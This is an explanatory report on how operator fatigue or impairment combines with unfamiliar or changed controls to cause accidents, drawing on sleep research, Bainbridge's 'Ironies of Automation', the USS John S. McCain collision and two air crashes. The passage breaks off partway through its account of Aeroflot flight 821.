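# How Operator Impairment and Interface Changes Combine to Cause Failures in Human-Automation Systems

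## What are operator impairment, interface change and joint failure?

In a human-automation system, people and automatic machines share a task, as in an airliner with its crew and autopilot, or a chemical plant and its control room. Such a system can fail because the operator is tired, drunk or ill, or because the controls and displays differ from the ones the operator learned. In some accidents investigators find both conditions, and then have the difficult job of working out what each one contributed.

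In a hypothetical case, a control-room operator near the end of a night shift hears a familiar alarm and presses the button at the lower left of the panel, where the "silence" button has been for six years. Engineers rearranged the panel over the weekend, and the lower-left button now stops a pump. A rested operator might well have read the new label, and the half-awake operator would have done no harm by pressing the same spot on the old panel.

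### Operator impairment

Operator impairment is a temporary loss of a person's normal ability to do a task, caused by fatigue, alcohol, drugs, illness or lack of oxygen. It does not include poor training, and even a very good operator may be impaired at five in the morning. Fatigue is reduced alertness from too little sleep, a long time awake, working during the body's night-time low, or a long time on one task.

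Several processes in the body produce fatigue over different timescales. Spaeth, Goel and Dinges (2012), in *Managing neurobehavioral capability when social expediency trumps biological imperatives*, describe a pressure to sleep that builds with each hour awake and falls during sleep. The circadian rhythm, a body clock, also raises and lowers alertness over about 24 hours. A slower process responds to sleep over many days, so the pressure builds faster than usual after several short nights. Researchers therefore separate acute sleep loss from chronic restriction. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* defines acute sleep loss as no sleep for at least one night, and restriction as shortened sleep over several nights in a row.

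The circadian low affects even people who have slept well. *Does our sleep debt affect patients' safety?* (Tewari, Soliz and colleagues, 2011) puts the natural peaks of sleepiness between 03:00 and 07:00 and between 13:00 and 16:00. *The effect of time on task, sleep deprivation, and time of day* cites an eleven-fold risk of a fatal highway crash at 04:00 compared with daytime, though darkness and the kind of driver who is out at that hour may account for part of the difference. In laboratory work that Spaeth and colleagues review, people on short sleep did worst at 08:00, after the overnight peak in sleepiness, and improved through the day, especially between 16:00 and 20:00.

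Sleep inertia, the grogginess just after waking, matters for anyone who is woken to take charge. Researchers often measure it with the Psychomotor Vigilance Test, in which people press a button as soon as a signal appears, and a response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. In *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, people who received no treatment for sleep inertia had 2.0 more lapses at 5 minutes after waking, and 1.3 more at 20 minutes, than at 55 minutes, even after a night of recovery sleep.

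Fatigue is dangerous at a control panel because it impairs people unevenly and is easy to miss. Spaeth and colleagues describe microsleeps, which are very brief episodes of sleep that interrupt waking despite the person's best efforts, and lapses that last from half a second to many seconds. Between these episodes the person may respond normally, so a colleague who glances over may see nothing wrong.

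Alcohol impairs people at doses well below many legal limits. *The interactive effects of extended wakefulness and low-dose alcohol on simulated driving* (Howard, Jackson and colleagues, 2007) cites a review of 200 papers that found worse reaction times and divided attention at blood alcohol concentrations as low as 0.03% (30 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood). An operator with a zero reading may still be impaired. According to *Sleep, Sleepiness, and Alcohol Use*, attention and reaction time stayed impaired for at least two hours after the body had broken down all the alcohol. Medicines can also impair operators. *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, a review of methods that judge sleepiness from eyelid closure, describes an experiment in which 15 adults drove a simulated highway at night. Their eyelid closure was greater after a benzodiazepine, a common type of sedative,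 than after a placebo. Hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body, is a risk for aircrew when a cabin loses pressure and for workers in badly ventilated spaces. It impairs judgement, including people's judgement of their own condition.

### How much lost sleep costs

The best-known figures on fatigue compare the effects of hours awake with those of alcohol. Dawson and Reid's *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (1997) compared people's performance on psychomotor tasks, which combine thinking and movement, during a long period awake and after drinking. According to Tewari and colleagues' summary, 17 hours awake lowered performance as much as a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, and 24 hours as much as 0.10%. Seventeen hours is an ordinary long day for someone who gets up at six and is still working at eleven at night.

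A study sponsored by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau partly supports the comparison. Its 39 participants, all from the transport industry or the army, stayed awake for 28 hours and also drank measured doses of alcohol that raised their blood alcohol concentration to as much as about 0.1%. After 17 to 19 hours awake, they did as badly as at 0.05%, or worse, on some tests but not others. The claim that 17 hours awake equals 0.05% therefore holds for certain tasks and can't be applied to work in general.

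Driving is closer to the jobs this report covers. In *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, Lowrie and Brownlow (2020) tested 30 young adults in a simulator three times: rested, after 24 hours awake, and rested with a blood alcohol level just over the Scottish limit of 0.05%. Mean braking reaction time was 1.67 seconds when rested, 1.76 after wine and 2.13 after the sleepless night. The spread between drivers more than doubled after the sleepless night. Some coped tolerably, but at least one fell asleep and veered off the simulated road.

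Sleep loss and alcohol can produce similar test scores but different visible signs. In *Sleep Deprivation Does Not Mimic Alcohol Intoxication* (2015), police officers gave roadside sobriety tests to 29 adults, once after a full night's rest and once after at least 24 hours awake, with alcohol on both occasions. Signs of impairment increased with blood alcohol but not with sleep loss. A supervisor who knows what drunkenness looks like can therefore miss exhaustion. Chemical tests don't solve this problem, because *Leveraging the Metabolic Fingerprint of Sleep Deprivation and Sleep Restriction* notes that sleep loss has no reliable biomarker. New Jersey's drowsy-driving law instead uses time awake, and treats a driver awake for more than 24 hours at the time of a fatal crash as reckless.

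Most tired operators, though, have had two weeks of short nights rather than one night without sleep. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen et al. (2003) studied this condition in 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. They randomly assigned people to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights, and kept others awake for three nights in a row. Everyone lived in the laboratory under continuous monitoring, whereas some earlier studies that found little harm had let people go home, where they could nap or drink coffee unobserved.

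People who slept four or six hours a night performed worse and worse on every task over the two weeks. By the end, their deficits matched those from one to two nights without any sleep. Across all the groups, lapses tracked the total time each person had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Sleepiness ratings rose at first and then barely changed, even as performance kept getting worse, and they did not reliably separate the four-hour group from the six-hour group.

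Later experiments fit this pattern. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, young men rated their sleepiness at 3.22 on a nine-point scale before a week of short nights, 4.66 after four nights and 4.73 after seven. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* shows that lapses accumulated much faster in the second week than in the first (slopes of 4.75 and 1.78) for people on five hours of sleep a night, but hardly any faster for people on six and a half.

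Tired people do notice some impairment. After one sleepless night, Lowrie and Brownlow's drivers reported feeling impaired, and their reports tracked their measured driving. After a cup of coffee, however, their rating of their own ability rose from 2.5 to 3.4 out of 5 while their lane-keeping got slightly worse. An operator's statement that they "felt fine" is weak evidence of whether they were impaired, especially after weeks of short sleep.

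### Interface change

Interface change is any difference between the controls and displays an operator learned and those now in use. The same panel can therefore be a changed interface for an operator just back from leave but a familiar one for the colleague who helped install it.

The simplest form of interface change is a redesign, as when a hospital buys new infusion pumps whose number keys run in the opposite order from the old ones. Operators can also move between existing machines, as pilots do when they switch between two variants of an airliner. Crews sometimes reconfigure equipment in the middle of a task, for instance by transferring control from one console to another, after which a lever that worked a minute earlier does nothing. A machine can also change its own mode, which determines what a given control or display means. For example, an autopilot that reaches its target altitude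 switches from climbing to holding level without anyone touching it. Operators usually get some notice of a redesign, and perhaps a training session, but the only sign of a mode change may be a new word on a screen.

Skills learned on one device can cause mistakes on another (negative transfer), and a person can act on a wrong belief about which mode the machine is in (mode confusion).

Fatigue may make such errors more likely. *Sleep Duration and Executive Function in Adults* reports that sleep-deprived people revert to habitual actions instead of goal-directed ones, and an interface change can make the habitual action wrong. Spaeth and colleagues describe a study of new parents in which those short of sleep were slower whenever the task switched. But the parents' sleep debt was self-reported, the study was correlational, and the same review lists several tests of planning and inhibition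 on which short sleep did not measurably impair performance. The evidence for pilots is even more limited. *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting* covers seven studies that followed pilots through 17 to 62 hours awake. Performance began to decline after about 18 to 21 hours, starting with working memory, but the review found no evidence on cognitive flexibility, the ability most relevant to changed controls.

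### Supervisory control and Bainbridge's ironies

In much modern equipment, the operator rarely controls the process directly. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, by Sheridan and Hennessy, defines supervisory control as a person starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Supervisors spend most of a quiet shift monitoring. Intervening often means a takeover, in which the person resumes control from the automation.

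Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of why this arrangement is hard on people. It describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated, which leaves that same operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator's two remaining duties are to watch the machine and to step in when it fails.

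Taking over from automation requires skills that the automation has allowed to decay. Experienced plant operators bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and oscillate around the target. A skilled operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one again. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge observes that manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, whereas someone who must take over at once starts almost without it. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has already gone wrong, so they call for unusual actions and an operator who is more skilled and less busy than average.

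Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 which found that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happens. Designers add alarms for that reason, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it is too late to recover. A deeper problem is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the plant installed it to decide faster and weigh more variables than a person can.

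"Ironies of Automation" bases its argument on the process-control and cockpit studies of its day, and Bainbridge wrote about operators in general, including rested ones. Fatigue strengthens the argument because monitoring is almost entirely sustained attention, and according to Spaeth and colleagues, sleep loss does more harm to tasks that demand more of it. The paper mentions a night shift only once, at a plant where operators switched the process to manual unless managers were present. Bainbridge attributes this to skill and self-respect, because operators want to know that they can still run the plant.

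Bainbridge also saw that computer displays would make interface changes routine. Some engineers had proposed screens that adjust to the operator's apparent skill. She replied that nobody knew how much confusion such changes would cause when the operator did not control them, since people need time to shift from monitoring to controlling even when they choose when to do so.

### Three meanings of "jointly"

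When an accident report lists both a tired operator and a new panel, saying that they were "jointly" involved can mean three different things. The weakest claim is that both conditions were present, though one of them may have made no difference. Many people work tired and much equipment is new, so the two will sometimes coincide by chance.

A stronger claim is that impairment and interface change each added risk of their own. Hospitals offer a rough parallel, with a doctor who doesn't know the patient in place of an operator who doesn't know the panel. Tewari and colleagues describe a New York study in which complications were more frequent when the patient's usual resident doctor was off duty and a colleague was covering. They infer that a tired doctor who knows the patient may give better care than a rested one who does not. If so, a roster that reduces fatigue by adding handovers can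 replace one hazard with another.

The strongest claim about a joint failure is that each condition made the other worse. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other, so the joint effect is not the sum of the two (whether risks should be added or multiplied to get that sum is disputed). Sleep research has measured an interaction between two forms of fatigue. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness, Circadian Phase* compares a control group with a group on chronically restricted sleep. At the most favourable combination of hours awake and body-clock time, the restricted group was no slower, with a mean reaction time of 297 milliseconds against 306 for the controls. At the least favourable, the means were 2,614 milliseconds for the restricted group and 571 for the controls. The restricted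 group's scores varied enormously at that point, so a few very long lapses probably account for much of the average. Even so, tests run only at the most favourable combination would have missed the harm from short sleep.

The three claims call for different fixes. If a rested colleague would have pressed the same lower-left button, a better roster would not have kept the pump running. If tiredness and the new layout each added its own share of risk, a better roster removes only the risk from tiredness. If they made each other worse, fixing either one removes its own share and the extra risk from the combination.

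## What went wrong aboard the USS John S. McCain?

At 05:24 on 21 August 2017, before sunrise, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain turned left across the path of a slower tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. The tanker's bow opened a hole 28 feet wide in the destroyer's side. Ten sailors died in a sleeping compartment that probably flooded in under a minute, and another 48 were injured. The destroyer's steering worked throughout, but the crew thought it had failed because they hadn't noticed that control of the rudder had moved to the next seat at the same console.

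Operator impairment and interface change were both present, as most of the people on the bridge were short of sleep and the ship had carried the console for only about a year. The US Navy and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) weighed these factors differently in their investigations. The Navy published *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* in November 2017, and the NTSB published *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* in 2019.

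### The console

In 2016 the Navy replaced the McCain's traditional steering controls with a touch-screen system, the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, report that a destroyer's bridge could hold a dozen or more sailors before the change, while the new system would let as few as three navigate the ship.

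The main console had two seats side by side, the helm and the lee helm. A sailor at either one could steer, control the speed, or do both. Sailors could also take control from other bridge stations or from after steering, an auxiliary station towards the stern that the crew mans in an emergency.

Because many stations could move the same rudders, the system needed a rule for which one had control. In the normal mode, called computer-assisted manual, steering moved to another station only after a person at each of the two stations pressed a button. In backup manual mode, the software continuously offered steering to all the other stations, and a sailor at any of them could take it without anyone else's agreement. Miller and colleagues explain that this would let sailors elsewhere steer at once if an attack destroyed the bridge. But it also meant that one person's mistake could transfer steering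 without the sailor who lost it doing anything or even knowing. The only sign at each seat was the name of the station in control, in a small box of green text slightly larger than 12-point type.

The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, often chose backup manual anyway. According to *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's digest of both official reports, the written guidance made computer-assisted manual the normal mode, but crews on the McCain and similar ships commonly used the backup. Sanchez told the NTSB that it gave a more direct link between the console and the steering. He also had reason to distrust the automated functions. Miller and colleagues count 63 alerts from the system in August 2017 alone. Most were about steering, and most were cleared quickly. Another false alarm came at about 04:35 on the morning of the collision, and within a minute or so Sanchez ordered the helmsman into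 backup manual.

The McCain has two propeller shafts, and a sailor can control their throttles separately or link them, which the Navy calls ganging. When the throttles are ganged, moving one on-screen slider changes both shafts. When they are unganged, each slider changes only its own shaft, and the ship turns if the two push unequally. Sailors ganged the throttles with a small check box on the screen. To move the throttles to another seat, they had to transfer one shaft at a time, which unganged them.

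The crew could not have learned this from the documents on board. According to Soule, the NTSB found that the Navy's operating procedures had no steps for transferring engine control between bridge stations or ganging throttles, and did not warn that some actions unganged them automatically. The technical manual did not explain what the "ganged" indicator meant. ProPublica's journalists had the same problem when they built a replica of the console for *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, and had to ask a former Navy technician and a McCain watchstander how the menus worked.

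### The last five minutes

At 05:18 the McCain was steering a course of 230 degrees, roughly south-west, at 20 knots and overtaking other ships, some as close as 600 yards. The helmsman was holding between one and four degrees of right rudder to counter the current. He had taken over a few minutes earlier so another sailor could eat, and according to Miller and colleagues, he had steered the ship alone only six times before.

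At 05:19 the captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and manage the throttles together, and ordered the two jobs split. The helmsman would keep steering while a second sailor ran the throttles from the lee helm. According to Professional Mariner, a trade magazine, the second sailor had been about to go to breakfast. At the previous afternoon's navigation briefing, nobody had mentioned splitting the jobs, and the helmsman could remember doing it only once or twice.

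The boatswain's mate of the watch, a more experienced sailor, leaned over the helm screen to transfer throttle control to the lee helm. At 05:20:39, before control of the first throttle had transferred, steering control shifted to the lee helm and the steering mode changed from backup manual to computer-assisted manual. Nobody has established who caused this. The helmsman, the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate all denied touching any control that could have done it, though the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate said they had been transferring thrust. Navy tests and the system's logs showed no malfunction, so investigators concluded that someone had pressed the wrong control.

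When control of the steering moved to the lee helmsman, the rudders went to the centre. The helmsman turned his wheel a little to the left and then to the right, and the ship did not respond. A real steering failure would have felt the same to him. The captain had ordered only the speed control moved, the system had been raising steering alerts all month, and the only sign that the steering had not failed was a line of small green text. So the helmsman called out a loss of steering. The lee helmsman thought he was controlling only the throttles and had no reason to steer.

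The first step in the emergency procedure for lost steering was to press a large red override button at the helm, which would have returned control to the helmsman immediately. He did not press it because he thought it sent steering to the stern. The officer of the deck, who was responsible for the ship's safe navigation, told him to go to the next step. She told investigators that she believed the system was already in backup manual, but it had left that mode at 05:20:39. The crew switched to the ship's standby steering units, which made no difference because the original units were working.

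Meanwhile, control of the port throttle had moved to the lee helm at 05:20:47, but the emergency interrupted the boatswain's mate before he could transfer the starboard throttle. That transfer happened at 05:22:04, but the throttles were not ganged, or linked to move together. A second later the captain ordered the ship slowed to 10 knots. When the lee helmsman reduced the throttle, only the port shaft slowed.

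The US Navy's timeline gives the ship's heading as this went on.

| Time | Heading | Port / starboard shaft (rpm) | Station holding the steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:21 | 228.7° | 87 / 87 | Lee helm |
| 05:22:04 | 216.1° | 87 / 87 | Lee helm |
| 05:22:40 | 204.4° | 44 / 87 | Lee helm |
| 05:23:06 | 192° | 32 / 87 | After steering |
| 05:23:24 | 182.8° | Matched | Helm |
| 05:23:44 | 177° | Matched | After steering |

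In the first minute, with the rudders centred and the current pushing it, the ship drifted about 13 degrees to the left. It swung another 33 degrees in the next 80 seconds, as the starboard shaft turned nearly twice as fast as the port shaft, or faster. At 05:22:45 the executive officer, the second in command, noticed that the ship was not slowing as it should. The captain responded by ordering 5 knots, which slowed the port shaft further and made the imbalance worse. The lee helmsman matched the throttles at 05:23:24.

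The attempt to recover steering was the final contributor to the collision. Sailors in after steering took control at 05:23:01, but fifteen seconds later it was back at the helm. Miller and colleagues, writing for ProPublica, attribute this to the same misunderstanding about the red button, saying that someone on the bridge pressed it to send steering aft and instead took control back from the sailors there. In Professional Mariner's account, nobody pressed the bridge button at any point, but the Navy's log shows the helm taking control at 05:23:16 in backup manual, which fits ProPublica's account better.

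The after steering station took control again at 05:23:27. The sailor there had not checked the console's rudder setting, which was 33 degrees left, before accepting control. The rudders moved hard to port, towards the tanker. The crew applied 15 degrees of right rudder, which had almost stopped the swing by 05:23:44, but the ships collided 14 seconds later. According to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds': Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided*, the destroyer could still have escaped until about half a minute before impact. That was almost exactly when after steering took control.

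Neither ship radioed the other or sounded the five short blasts that warn of danger.

### Who was on the bridge

The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, according to NTSB data reported by Professional Mariner. The lee helmsman said he had not slept the night before. The conning officer, who gives the steering orders, had slept three hours, and several other officers about four. The captain had slept five hours and the executive officer four, and both described their sleep as "poor".

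If the lee helmsman had got up at an ordinary hour the day before, he had been awake for about 22 hours, well past the point at which the Australian volunteers did as badly on some tasks as they did after drinking. Seapower's *Fatigue at Sea* reports that the NTSB noted the collision also fell within the circadian low. Watch times on the McCain shifted from day to day (the Navy later ordered fixed ones), which made it harder to sleep at a regular hour. The captain went to his cabin at 17:30 and returned to the bridge at 01:15, but he got only five hours of poor sleep, perhaps because he was trying to sleep in the early evening, when the body clock tends to keep people alert.

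Two of the three sailors at the console, the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate, were on loan from the USS Antietam, a cruiser that was under repair after running aground and did not have the touch-screen system. Both arrived in late May 2017. Soule notes that the captain signed the boatswain's mate's qualification on the day the sailor came aboard, before he had used the McCain's bridge equipment at sea, and that the lee helmsman qualified about eight weeks before the collision. The qualification standard did not require either man to show that he could transfer steering or engine control between stations. The chief petty officer who trained them had received between 30 minutes and an hour of instruction.

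The helmsman, by contrast, was a novice. He had joined the Navy in February and the McCain in May, so the console was not an interface change for him. The officers were inexperienced too. The officer of the deck had held her qualification for three weeks, and the conning officer had been on the ship for less than two months.

Nobody knows who moved the steering, or with what action, so the evidence can't show negative transfer, in which a habit the two sailors had learned on the Antietam would have guided the action. Their Antietam experience did clearly affect their training. The chief petty officer told a court that he had cleared them without proper training partly because of their earlier qualifications.

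### Two official accounts

The Navy and the NTSB agree on most of what happened. They differ on what mattered.

The Navy's report listed three causes: a loss of situational awareness after mistakes with the steering and propulsion controls in heavy traffic, a failure to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, and the watchstanders' weak knowledge of the system. In a public summary, the Navy blamed "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance" and called poor knowledge of the console a major contributing factor. The Navy held that a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship is absolute, and attributed many of the decisions behind the collision to Sanchez's poor judgement.

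Fatigue plays little part in this account. In the same publication, fatigue has its own heading in the findings on the USS Fitzgerald, a destroyer that had collided with a container ship off Japan two months earlier. The McCain findings have headings for training, seamanship and leadership, but none for fatigue.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the destroyer, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The contributing factors were the bridge team's loss of situation awareness, its failure to follow the emergency procedure, and the use of backup manual mode. Professional Mariner quotes the investigators as finding that the console's design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) quotes a finding that the watchstanders,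 "particularly the lee helmsman, were acutely fatigued", and that this affected their awareness and their response to the emergency. Soule adds that the NTSB criticised the Navy for having no programme to manage fatigue and no standard for rest before a watch.

The NTSB did not include fatigue in its statement of probable cause, even as a contributing factor. It treated fatigue as something that weakened the crew's response and did not find that it started the emergency, so calling the McCain collision a "fatigue accident" goes beyond the NTSB's findings.

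The Navy and the NTSB probably disagreed partly because they had different purposes. The Navy was deciding whom to discipline. It relieved both the captain and the executive officer and charged Sanchez with homicide, but dropped that charge before he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The NTSB doesn't discipline anyone and addresses its recommendations to organisations. The Navy would therefore tend to blame a sailor for a training failure that the NTSB would blame on the system.

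The NTSB's case about the console is stronger than the Navy's. Paradies (2017), who works on accident analysis, objected within days of the Navy's report that it had treated a human factors problem as a training problem. The Navy's wider review of its Pacific collisions, quoted by Miller and colleagues, had already found "known vulnerabilities" in how the system shifted steering and thrust. The Navy then told the captain of every destroyer with the system to split the helm between two sailors, as Sanchez had ordered at 05:19, and announced a return to physical throttles. A Navy spokesman still maintained that the navigation system had not played a major role. The Navy has a stronger case on seamanship. Neither the console nor the sleep data excuses the bridge team's failure to use the radio, which the NTSB also criticized.

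In a third official account, Singapore's transport ministry blamed a "series of missteps" by the destroyer's crew and found that the tanker's crew had done too little to avoid the collision, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*.

### What fatigue could explain

Several causes of the accident were in place before anyone lost sleep that night. Sanchez had preferred backup manual mode since the system's sea trials and had discussed it with other captains in port. The manuals lacked the steps for transferring thrust, and the qualification standard did not test them. Many sailors on the McCain wrongly believed that the red button sent steering to the stern, and one night of lost sleep is very unlikely to have caused that belief. A rested helmsman who believed it would have been just as reluctant to press the button.

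It is harder to judge whether fatigue caused the accidental transfer. The sailor at the lee helm had not slept, and fatigue makes slips more likely, but rested people also press the wrong item on a menu. The two-person step exists to catch such slips. In computer-assisted manual mode, the other sailor would have had to confirm the transfer and could have asked why it was requested. Backup manual mode did not require confirmation, so the transfer would have gone through even if the sailor who made it had been rested.

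Fatigue more plausibly explains what people failed to notice. The NTSB found that on a similar destroyer, displays of shaft speed and propeller pitch were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge. Yet the throttles stayed mismatched for over a minute with 14 people there. A crew that short of sleep would be expected to miss things, but the helmsman had just announced a steering failure, which would have drawn a rested crew's eyes to the rudder too. Miller and colleagues describe the captain staring at an indicator that showed the rudders centred while the ship swung left. He had seconds to work out that the propellers were turning the ship, on a system whose documents never explained ganging. Forty seconds after the first order to slow, the executive officer, on four hours of poor sleep, did notice that the ship wasn't slowing properly.

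The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box that joined the throttles, but the logs show that they stayed separate. He may have had a lapse or misremembered, which would fit a sleepless night. The system may also have failed to register his tap on the screen. With physical levers, he could have seen and felt that one was further forward than the other.

There is even less evidence about fatigue in after steering. The sailor there who took control without checking the rudder setting was not one of the 14 people on the bridge, so their sleep figures don't cover him. The ship sounded the wake-up call at 05:00, and some of the people who hurried to after steering may have been awake for less than half an hour, but no published finding is based on this.

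The Fitzgerald is a rough comparison because it did not have the touch-screen system, but the Navy did count fatigue among its failings. Its officer of the deck also failed to sound the danger signal or radio the other ship, so that part of the McCain's failure could have happened without a confusing console. Other destroyers had used the new system for years without a major accident, presumably with plenty of tired sailors on watch. Comparing two ships can't show how much each condition contributed, especially as the same overstretched fleet had trained and rostered both crews.

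The McCain's navigator, operations officer and executive officer all recommended bringing the sea and anchor detail to the bridge early. This is the larger team, with more specialised ship handlers, that the Navy uses in narrow waters. The captain, Sanchez, scheduled it for 06:00, so the ship would enter the strait without the extra handlers. According to Miller and colleagues, he wanted his sailors to get an extra hour of sleep because he had heard that some of the Fitzgerald's crew had been working 100-hour weeks. The Navy concluded that the collision would probably not have happened if he had called the team well before the strait.

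## Which other accidents pair an impaired operator with unfamiliar controls?

The evidence from the McCain could not show negative transfer, but the NTSB found it in a crash eight months earlier. On the night of 29 December 2016, a Cessna Citation CJ4 light business jet (N614SB) took off from Cleveland's lakefront airport and crashed into Lake Erie about 70 seconds later, killing the pilot and his five passengers. *Aviation Accident Summary CEN17FA072* reproduces the NTSB's finding that the pilot became spatially disoriented, meaning he lost his sense of how the aircraft was tilted and moving. The NTSB listed fatigue, mode confusion about the autopilot, and "negative learning transfer" from his previous jet as contributing factors.

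### The Citation CJ4

The pilot owned the aircraft and had 1,205 hours of flight time, including 372.9 in a smaller Cessna jet, the 510 Mustang, which he had owned for about two years. Three weeks before the crash, he qualified to fly the CJ4 without a second pilot, and nine days later he took a simulator course. He had 56.5 hours in the CJ4's family of jets, only 8.7 of them in command.

According to AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, the two jets have different autopilot controls. In the Mustang, the autopilot button is near the centre of the lower row of the panel, and a light beside it comes on when the autopilot engages. In the CJ4, the button is second from the right in the upper row and has no light. The only sign that the autopilot is on appears along the top of the primary flight display, the main instrument screen. A CJ4 pilot would therefore see no light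 beside the button he pressed, whether or not it was the right one.

This pilot had already made that mistake in training. According to Plane & Pilot's *IFR And A Black Hole*, his instructor said he twice pressed the wrong button while trying to engage the autopilot. The examiner who tested him reported "no issues at all".

According to the NTSB, the two aircraft also had different attitude indicators, which show how far the aircraft is banked and whether its nose is up or down. The CJ4 has an "inside-out" display, in which the aircraft symbol stays still and the horizon tilts, as it does through the windscreen. The NTSB described the Mustang's as "outside-in", with a fixed horizon and a small aircraft that tilts. In a right bank, the horizon line on an inside-out display slopes down to the left. A pilot who mistook that line for his own wings would think he was banking left and would roll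 further right to correct.

The controller told the pilot to turn right, out over the lake, and hold 2,000 feet. The jet left the ground at 22:56:48. The last weather report before take-off, included in Aviation Safety Network's record, gave broken cloud at 1,300 feet, so the pilot soon had only his instruments to go by. The jet was climbing at more than 6,000 feet a minute. An automated voice called "altitude" at 22:57:09 and again 14 seconds later, but the jet kept climbing to about 2,900 feet. The bank reached 62 degrees and the nose dropped to 15 degrees below the horizon. The pilot twice answered the tower without pressing the transmit button. Warnings of the bank angle and the rate of descent sounded, followed by seven calls to "pull up", and the cockpit recording ended at 22:57:58.

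An autopilot set to 2,000 feet would not have flown that path, so the NTSB inferred that it was off. The pilot's instructor had taught him to engage it once he was at least 300 feet up, so he had probably tried to. If he thought he had succeeded, he had less reason to watch his instruments. But AOPA notes that the crash damaged the flight data recorder's memory chip and that much of the instrument panel was never found. Nobody knows whether he pressed a button, or which one. In its analysis, the NTSB called it "possible" that the panel differences led to mode confusion and that the attitude display hindered his recovery, but its statement of probable cause omits "possible" in both cases. The flight path is also weak evidence that he rolled the wrong way, because the bank decreased from 62 degrees to about 25 before impact.

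The evidence that he was fatigued comes mostly from estimates of how long he had slept and been awake. Investigators used phone records and interviews with colleagues to estimate that he slept about 8, 9.5 and 7.5 hours on the three nights before the crash and got up at 6 a.m. that day. He was not short of sleep, but he had been awake for nearly 17 hours, which is around the point at which impairment begins to appear in the studies described earlier. The NTSB called him "likely fatigued", which is reasonable, though the impairment may have been mild. The remains were too limited for toxicology tests, so alcohol and medicines can't be ruled in or out.

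The departure was dangerous even for a pilot who was neither impaired nor unfamiliar with the controls. FLYING reports that almost exactly nine years earlier, an airline transport pilot with 18,600 hours flew a propeller aircraft into the same lake just after leaving the same airport at night. Another pilot wrote to the NTSB that turning out over the water there was like entering "a black hole".

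AOPA suggests that a more familiar aircraft would have left no doubt about the autopilot, and that a better-rested pilot would probably have checked his instruments more carefully. The unfamiliar panel made it necessary to check, which people do less well after long hours awake. But he had pressed the wrong buttons in training, which shows that the panel could confuse him on an ordinary lesson. There is no comparable evidence that he would have noticed the error if he had been awake for fewer hours.

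### Aeroflot flight 821

At 05:10 on 14 September 2008, a Boeing 737 operated by the regional airline Aeroflot-Nord crashed on approach to Perm, Russia, killing all 88 people on board. The *Final Report* of the Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents in Russia and other former Soviet states, contains better evidence of both impairment and negative transfer than investigators could collect in the CJ4 case.

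Both pilots had come from the Tupolev Tu-134, a Soviet airliner with an outside-in attitude indicator, whereas the 737 has an inside-out one. The captain had 2,700 hours as a co-pilot on the Tupolev and 1,190 on the 737, and he flew the Tupolev again for four months after his 737 course. Instructors at his training school in Denver had noticed that Russian pilots in general had trouble recovering from banks because the indicators showed roll differently. This is evidence of negative transfer in pilots with no sign of impairment, though it rests on the instructors' impressions rather than measurements.

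A working group of test pilots and airline pilots advised the committee that Western civil aircraft have inside-out attitude displays, and that Western airline pilots train only on that type. This is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's description of the American-built Mustang. If the NTSB was wrong about the Mustang, the attitude display no longer supports its finding of negative transfer in the CJ4 crash, and the finding rests on the button and the missing light.

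The 737 at Perm also had unequal engines. Since 6 August, its right engine had produced up to 20% more thrust than its left at medium power when the throttles were level. The autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, masked the imbalance by holding the throttles up to 15 degrees apart, although the maintenance manual allowed only 6. Crews reported the gap, but mechanics did not follow the manual's repair procedure. During the approach, the autothrottle disconnected, as designed, when the thrust became too uneven, and the crew did not switch it back on. The co-pilot, who was at the controls and had never flown this particular aircraft, moved the throttles together as he would on any other 737, and the aircraft began to roll left.

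The autopilot held the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel to the right, until it could correct no further. The bank passed 30 degrees before the co-pilot reacted, and he accidentally disconnected the autopilot while correcting the bank. Over the next two minutes the aircraft climbed when it should have descended, and its speed fell three times to about 20 knots below the target. The captain was on the radio, asking to land without going around. For about 25 seconds the pilots made almost no control inputs, and the aircraft slowly banked left again.

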